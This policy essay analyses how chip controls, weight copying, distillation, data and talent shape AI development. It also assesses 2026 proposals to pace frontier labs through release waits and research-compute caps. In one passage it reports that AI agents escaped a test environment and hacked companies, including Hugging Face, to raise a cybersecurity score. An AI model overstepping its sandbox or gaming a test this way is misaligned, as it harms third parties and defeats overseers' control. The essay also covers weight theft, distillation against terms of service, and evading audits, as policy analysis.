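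The reply is convincing about which laboratories lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference with better methods. Laboratories with more compute can test more ideas and copy whatever the others publish. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

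Chip controls may still do little to stop poorer laboratories from inventing new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and concluded that rival states probably already have enough hardware for such research. Yet Epoch AI finds that most of the compute spending at AI laboratories goes on experiments. Both can be true if a single successful idea needs few chips but finding it takes many failed experiments.

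Staying ahead does not remove a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, though, unless the leaders' defences arrive first and people use them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case where defences might not arrive in time. In October 2026 its researchers found that a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so users remained exposed until the update arrived, even though defenders had found the flaws first.

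### Copying a finished model

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which anyone with a gigabit connection can copy in a little over two hours.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. It estimated a wider gap in hacking ability, six to seven months, in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for the hacking gap.

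The real gap is probably somewhat larger than the general figure. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. These comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models. Still, an ability that appears in a commercial product is likely to be available for download within a year if someone keeps publishing model weights. That depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, and companies do change their policies. Meta, for example, argued for open models in 2024 but has since moved towards closed ones.

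A developer cannot take back model weights it has released. It can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines, and Barnett notes that no state could prove to another that every copy was gone. With an online service, the company can block a user, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and Ansari reports that retraining a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain it.

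Theft has the same result, except that only the thief has the copy. The victim may never find out, so the public record is a poor guide to how common theft is. Insiders are a risk as well as hackers. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A laboratory can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave its machines. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than 11 days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice.

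Model weights, like encryption software, spread as files that no export office can recall. But encryption runs on any computer, while a one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about seven Nvidia H200s. That is a low barrier for a company or a criminal group with money, and it falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less before. Scarce hardware mainly limits who can train the next model and run many copies of the current one. A rival needs to do both to keep up, but someone may be able to misuse one particular ability without doing either.

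### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation copies part of a model's ability without its weights. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling the company's model Claude, against its terms of service, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reports more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

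According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect answers from its models. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A US government advisory named both DeepSeek and Moonshot that month (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026).

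The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported on 20 July that the accused companies had not yet responded, but China's commerce ministry has. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry said the accusations had no legal basis.

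Sixteen million exchanges are evidence that someone tried hard, but we can't tell from that number how much the models improved. Epoch AI thinks that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1, a DeepSeek reasoning model. If all three laboratories' exchanges were the same length, Moonshot would have got about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek only about 1.2 billion. Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught that used its own model.

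Smaller models also benefit less from distillation. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 correctly answered 62 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent for R1 itself. One with 1.5 billion parameters answered 34 per cent correctly. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but not tenfold.

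Observers disagree most about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and which came close to the best American models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed little, if anything. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers saw no evidence of distillation. By contrast, Just Security, writing about China's progress in general, says that its efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Nobody outside Moonshot can compare K3 with a version trained without distillation, so the disagreement may remain unresolved.

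Anthropic argues that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes chip controls look less effective than they are, since part of China's progress comes from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound, if limited. A country that withholds chips loses some of the resulting delay if its companies sell model outputs to anyone with an account. Companies can check their customers more carefully or keep their best models to themselves, though keeping them back would reduce their revenue.

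### Data

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the progress researchers credit to better algorithms comes from better data. If so, someone who could withhold data would have strong control over AI development. But it is difficult to find data that one party controls and others can't replace.

Developers are running short of public text, but nobody can withhold it from them. Epoch AI has estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Websites can block the programs that collect text, but developers already have copies of most of it. A shortage would slow all developers somewhat, but it would not be a deliberate slowdown.

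Proprietary data comes closest to a chokepoint. It includes company records, private messages and the conversations that AI companies have with their own customers. The owners can refuse to sell it, and privacy law can forbid the sale. But many owners each hold a small part of what a general-purpose model learns from, and a law in one country wouldn't stop foreign developers from using the data they have. A refusal would matter more in a narrow field, such as medicine, where a few institutions hold most of the records.

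Laboratories also pay people to make data. Experts write problems and mark answers, and programmers build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises and gets scored on. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reports that nearly half of Scale AI's new projects to support model training involved such environments. Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, mostly from large laboratories by Millidge's account. A laboratory that lost one of these big suppliers could hire the same people directly, because the suppliers mostly sell skilled people's time.

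Anyone with a good model and the chips to run it can produce plenty of machine-generated data, so a government that limits chips also limits this kind of data. As public text runs out and laboratories generate more of their own, data should become less of a separate input and depend more on compute.

### Where researchers work

MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those it ranked in the top fifth in 2022, 42 per cent worked in the United States, down from 59 per cent in 2019, and 28 per cent worked in China, up from 11 per cent. Almost half of the 2022 group had taken their first degree in China. The figures are old and leave out people at companies that no longer publish their best work, but they show a workforce concentrated in two countries and able to move between them.

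High pay keeps many Chinese AI researchers in America. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. If the American government expelled them, it would be sending trained staff to China, much as the Soviet Union gave up trained staff to its rivals when it let its captured centrifuge scientists go home.

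Within a country, knowledge spreads when staff change employers. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can leave one laboratory for another. Epoch AI notes that researchers move both ways between richer and poorer laboratories, and that the richest can outbid the rest for the researchers they want.

Much of what these researchers know is tacit, and there is some evidence of how much this slows imitators. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing it. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the leaders' methods. Grok 3 suggests that having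 plenty of chips doesn't immediately make up for a lack of skill. But these delays are measured in months, while Pakistan took six years to make Khan's stolen centrifuge design work.

Barnett thinks that to last more than a few months, a treaty would need to restrict some research as well as chips, and suggests that inspectors regularly interview researchers. Few people can push the frontier forward, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might struggle to hide their absence. Interviews fail if the researchers move to a country that refuses inspectors, or if people no longer do the research.

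### When AI does the research

That assumption is weakening. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a very large piece of work on about 2 per cent of working days in the spring of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals.

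Tadepalli asks whether this could become self-sustaining, with AI progress speeding up even if nobody adds chips or people. In Tadepalli's model, two conditions must hold. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. It must also become cheaper to run quickly enough, or a fixed stock of chips cannot supply more research. For the second condition, each doubling of research effort has to produce at least one doubling of efficiency. Recent growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, give

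0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

which is only just enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could slow everything down.

The result implies that reducing efficiency gains by about 6 per cent could be enough to prevent the acceleration. But the plausible range for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52, so the reduction needed could be anywhere from zero to about 60 per cent. Nobody has a tested way to limit efficiency research by a chosen amount.

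Automation makes researchers more like the other inputs. *From Grind to Grasp* predicts that the machine computation used per improvement will rise while human effort falls. A laboratory with more chips could then run more automated researchers, which would widen its lead and make chip controls more effective. Interviews with human staff would reveal less about what a laboratory was doing. Anyone who copied the weights of a model that can do research would gain a research workforce, limited in size by their own supply of chips.

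## Limits on the few companies that lead AI development

A government can limit the companies that turn inputs such as chips into frontier models, instead of limiting the inputs themselves. These companies are few and easy to find. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, followed by other American companies such as Meta and SpaceX's xAI. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, but Google is American. The main foreign competitors are Chinese, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu.

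A single frontier training run is not what keeps others out. The largest one that Epoch AI has estimated would take about 145,000 H100 chips 100 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), the run costs

145,000 × 2,400 hours × $2 ≈ $700 million

Many large companies and most rich states could pay for one frontier training run. Far fewer have the researchers, or can afford both the experiments that come before a run and a new data centre every year or two.

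The leaders are also close together. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. A government can easily give orders to so few companies, but others could soon take their place because the gaps are short.

### Delaying releases and delaying development

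In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

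The government could therefore take a finished model off the market quickly, using a law written for other purposes. But withdrawing a model doesn't in itself stop the company from training the next one. It may even help the company do so, because the chips that ran the withdrawn model can be used for research.

One company did pause development that summer, but because of an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No other company had to pause.

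A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

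By September Amodei wanted to start slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents could have turned the Hugging Face incident into a catastrophe. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Altman promised the same in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the call. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but none of these companies had yet accepted a limit.

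In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) came closer to limiting development. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. The law would also let the government block both training runs and releases. Anthropic itself put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, adopted a 14-day version of the wait, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

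### What people mean by pacing

The policy writer Anton Leicht objects that pacing has no agreed meaning, and the proposals do define it differently. Parrack defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a certain capability, and includes a temporary halt among its options. Amodei says pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and giving outsiders time to confirm it, and does not mean halting training or technical progress.

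The June withdrawal was nearly the opposite of Parrack's version, since it stopped deployment but not research. The September support also looks firmer than it was, because two company heads can both endorse pacing while one means a few weeks of extra testing and the other means a limit on research. Holding them to a commitment requires a specific number, and the proposals published since then contain some.

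### A wait before a new model helps build the next

A company can normally use a new model as soon as it works for research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and producing training data for the next model. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for any work that makes future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait.

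Research continues during the wait with the previous model, so the company loses only the difference between the two. If both speeds stay constant, the delay from one wait is

delay = length of wait × (1 − speed with old model ÷ speed with new model)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2 times as fast. Waiting 60 days to use the new model then sets research back by 60 × (1 − 1.7/2) = 9 days. If the new model instead made research three times as fast as the old one did, the same wait would set it back by 40 days. The measure therefore has little effect while models improve gradually and more when they improve in large jumps, but a single wait can never delay research by more than its own length.

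Researchers have simulated the total effect over several generations of models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Because the two papers share a model, their similar results are not independent confirmation. The table includes the research cap described below.

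| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
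| 15 per cent cap on research compute | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

Lifland calls the estimate for the longer wait generous because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule for "significantly" more capable models would let a company put a series of slightly better models to work immediately. He also thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that.

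Lifland and colleagues earlier suggested a stricter version, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months before. That should burden companies more, because the models they could use would be much further behind the newest ones.

### A cap on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement brings the next one sooner.

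Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used and details such as who started it. Software and staff would sort the jobs, counting any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as something else. An outside auditor would check the results.

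In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. After a reallocation somewhat less strict than the 15 per cent cap, it uses 19 per cent for research and 51 per cent to serve customers. The company keeps all its chips and can buy more, so the cap slows research without reducing how much AI people can use.

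The estimate of a year is easy to check roughly. Going from 64 to 15 per cent divides research compute by about 4.3. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, research slows by a factor of about 2.1. If T is the time the explosion would have taken without the cap, and *a* is the power of compute with which speed rises (0.5 for a square root), then

delay = T × ((64 ÷ 15)ᵃ − 1)

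| Time to an explosion without the cap | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1 year | 7 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 3 years | 20 months | 38 months | 63 months |

The middle figure matches Larsen and Dean's estimate, but it assumes the explosion would otherwise come around the end of 2027. Their group expects something like that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027. They changed their forecast mainly because of a report by METR, an AI evaluation non-profit. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that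 METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

The forecast could easily be wrong. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November. That is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but also to distrust the model behind the delay estimates. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that a sudden takeoff is coming. If progress turns out slower, the same cap would produce a longer delay, but people would also have to keep it in place for much longer.

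The check also treats all research as equally useful. A company that loses three-quarters of its research compute will cancel its least promising experiments first, so its research should slow less than the formula suggests. But slower research also postpones the better models that would have sped up later research, and the formula leaves out this additional delay.

Companies would also try to get round the cap. In the longer version of the proposal on their website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic auditing method would not withstand such attempts. They worry that companies would mislabel projects or do research on compute outside the audit. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that cheated could use 21 per cent for research instead of 15 and work about 18 per cent faster. Most of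 the slowdown would remain, though an honest competitor would notice the difference.

A cap acts immediately because a company loses research compute on the day it begins, whereas a wait has almost no effect until a much better model exists. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by two members of the same group, therefore favours using both, if that is politically feasible.

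A cap may not be necessary if the aim is only to give safety researchers more compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can take that compute from customers or from capabilities research. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute early from customers to safety research cuts it to 51 per cent, and if the risk is 25 per cent, the same move cuts it to 14 per cent. Both results are within a percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research, and taking compute only from customers causes no delay. Gan assumes both the full-speed risks and the rate at which compute improves safety, but the model is still a useful challenge to Larsen and Dean, who would give most of the freed compute to customers.

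### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and its main competitors can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than a new company can.

The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not have to comply while it was small. This answers only part of the charge, because the costs would begin just as the start-up became a serious competitor. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further or to protect companies from lawsuits, which suggests that protection from regulators is not his main aim.

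The cap on research could suit established companies better than the rest of the plan would. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company has 2.7 times as much compute for paying customers after the change, and its competitors have to cut their research too. Companies that agreed to this among themselves might well break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A cap could still be good policy, but a regulator should expect the leading companies to prefer limits that help them earn more revenue.

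In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei may be sincere but thinks nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited in by a company can report a broken promise, but they can't punish it.

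### Pledges under competition

Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but still do better by racing, whatever the others choose. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider discussion. A company with a three-month lead that halved its speed would lose the lead in about six months if its rivals did not slow down.

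The voluntary steps so far are small, which is consistent with this account. Anthropic's wait is 14 days, although Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60, and he describes the company's steps as experiments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

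A company also interprets its own promises. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best previous sustained rate. In its filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

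Caution does not always cost a company money. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced the November steps, according to Parekh. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of fewer accidents, or judged that six weeks would make no difference. Parrack argues that recklessness can slow a company down, noting that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

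### If only American companies slow down

The usual objection is that China would catch up. Trump rejected a slowdown in September for this reason, saying the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way. China's foreign ministry also criticized the proposals, calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. It was responding partly to Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so its reply is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits that applied to both sides. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

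Parrack answers the concern about China by pointing to the American advantage in compute. He adds that slower research would give the laboratories time to protect their secrets, and he considers the American lead largely illusory while China can steal them. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to steal or distil. The risks Parrack lists include export controls failing and China pooling its compute when American companies can't.

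His figures can be combined with Larsen and Dean's to estimate how long an American lead would last under the 15 per cent cap. The cap would slow an American company's research to about 0.48 of its former speed. A Chinese company with 1/3.5 of the compute, divided between research and customers as the American company's was before the cap, would work at about 0.53 of that former speed, so a seven-month American lead would last more than ten years. If two Chinese companies of this size pooled their compute, they would work at 0.76, and the lead would last about two years.

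Those figures leave out copying. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average despite having much less compute, so in practice they have been improving as fast as the American ones. If they kept up that pace while the Americans slowed to 0.48, they would draw level in

7 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 13 months

After that they would have nobody ahead to copy, and a company working alone would drop to about 0.53, nearly the same as the capped Americans. On these rough numbers, most of the year's delay would remain even if China never agreed to it, but the Americans would lose their lead. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether one fears the technology more than the country that gets it first. A longer slowdown would also give Chinese companies more time to obtain chips. Lifland thinks reducing the risk enough would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and therefore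 wants a pause followed by an international agreement.

Followers inside the United States are easier to deal with. Suppose that a company has a tenth of the compute needed to match today's best models, that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, and that its own compute grows 2.5-fold. By the earlier formula, it gets there in

ln 10 / ln (3 × 2.5) ≈ 1.1 years

A law that named today's leaders would miss some of the companies that mattered a year later. A law that applied to any company whose models reached a given capability would cover an American newcomer as it caught up, so the newcomer could not overtake the others by ignoring the limits. A fixed capability level would soon cover dozens of companies, while one that rose with the frontier would keep the group small but leave models that had recently been at the frontier unregulated. Neither version would bind a developer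 in China.
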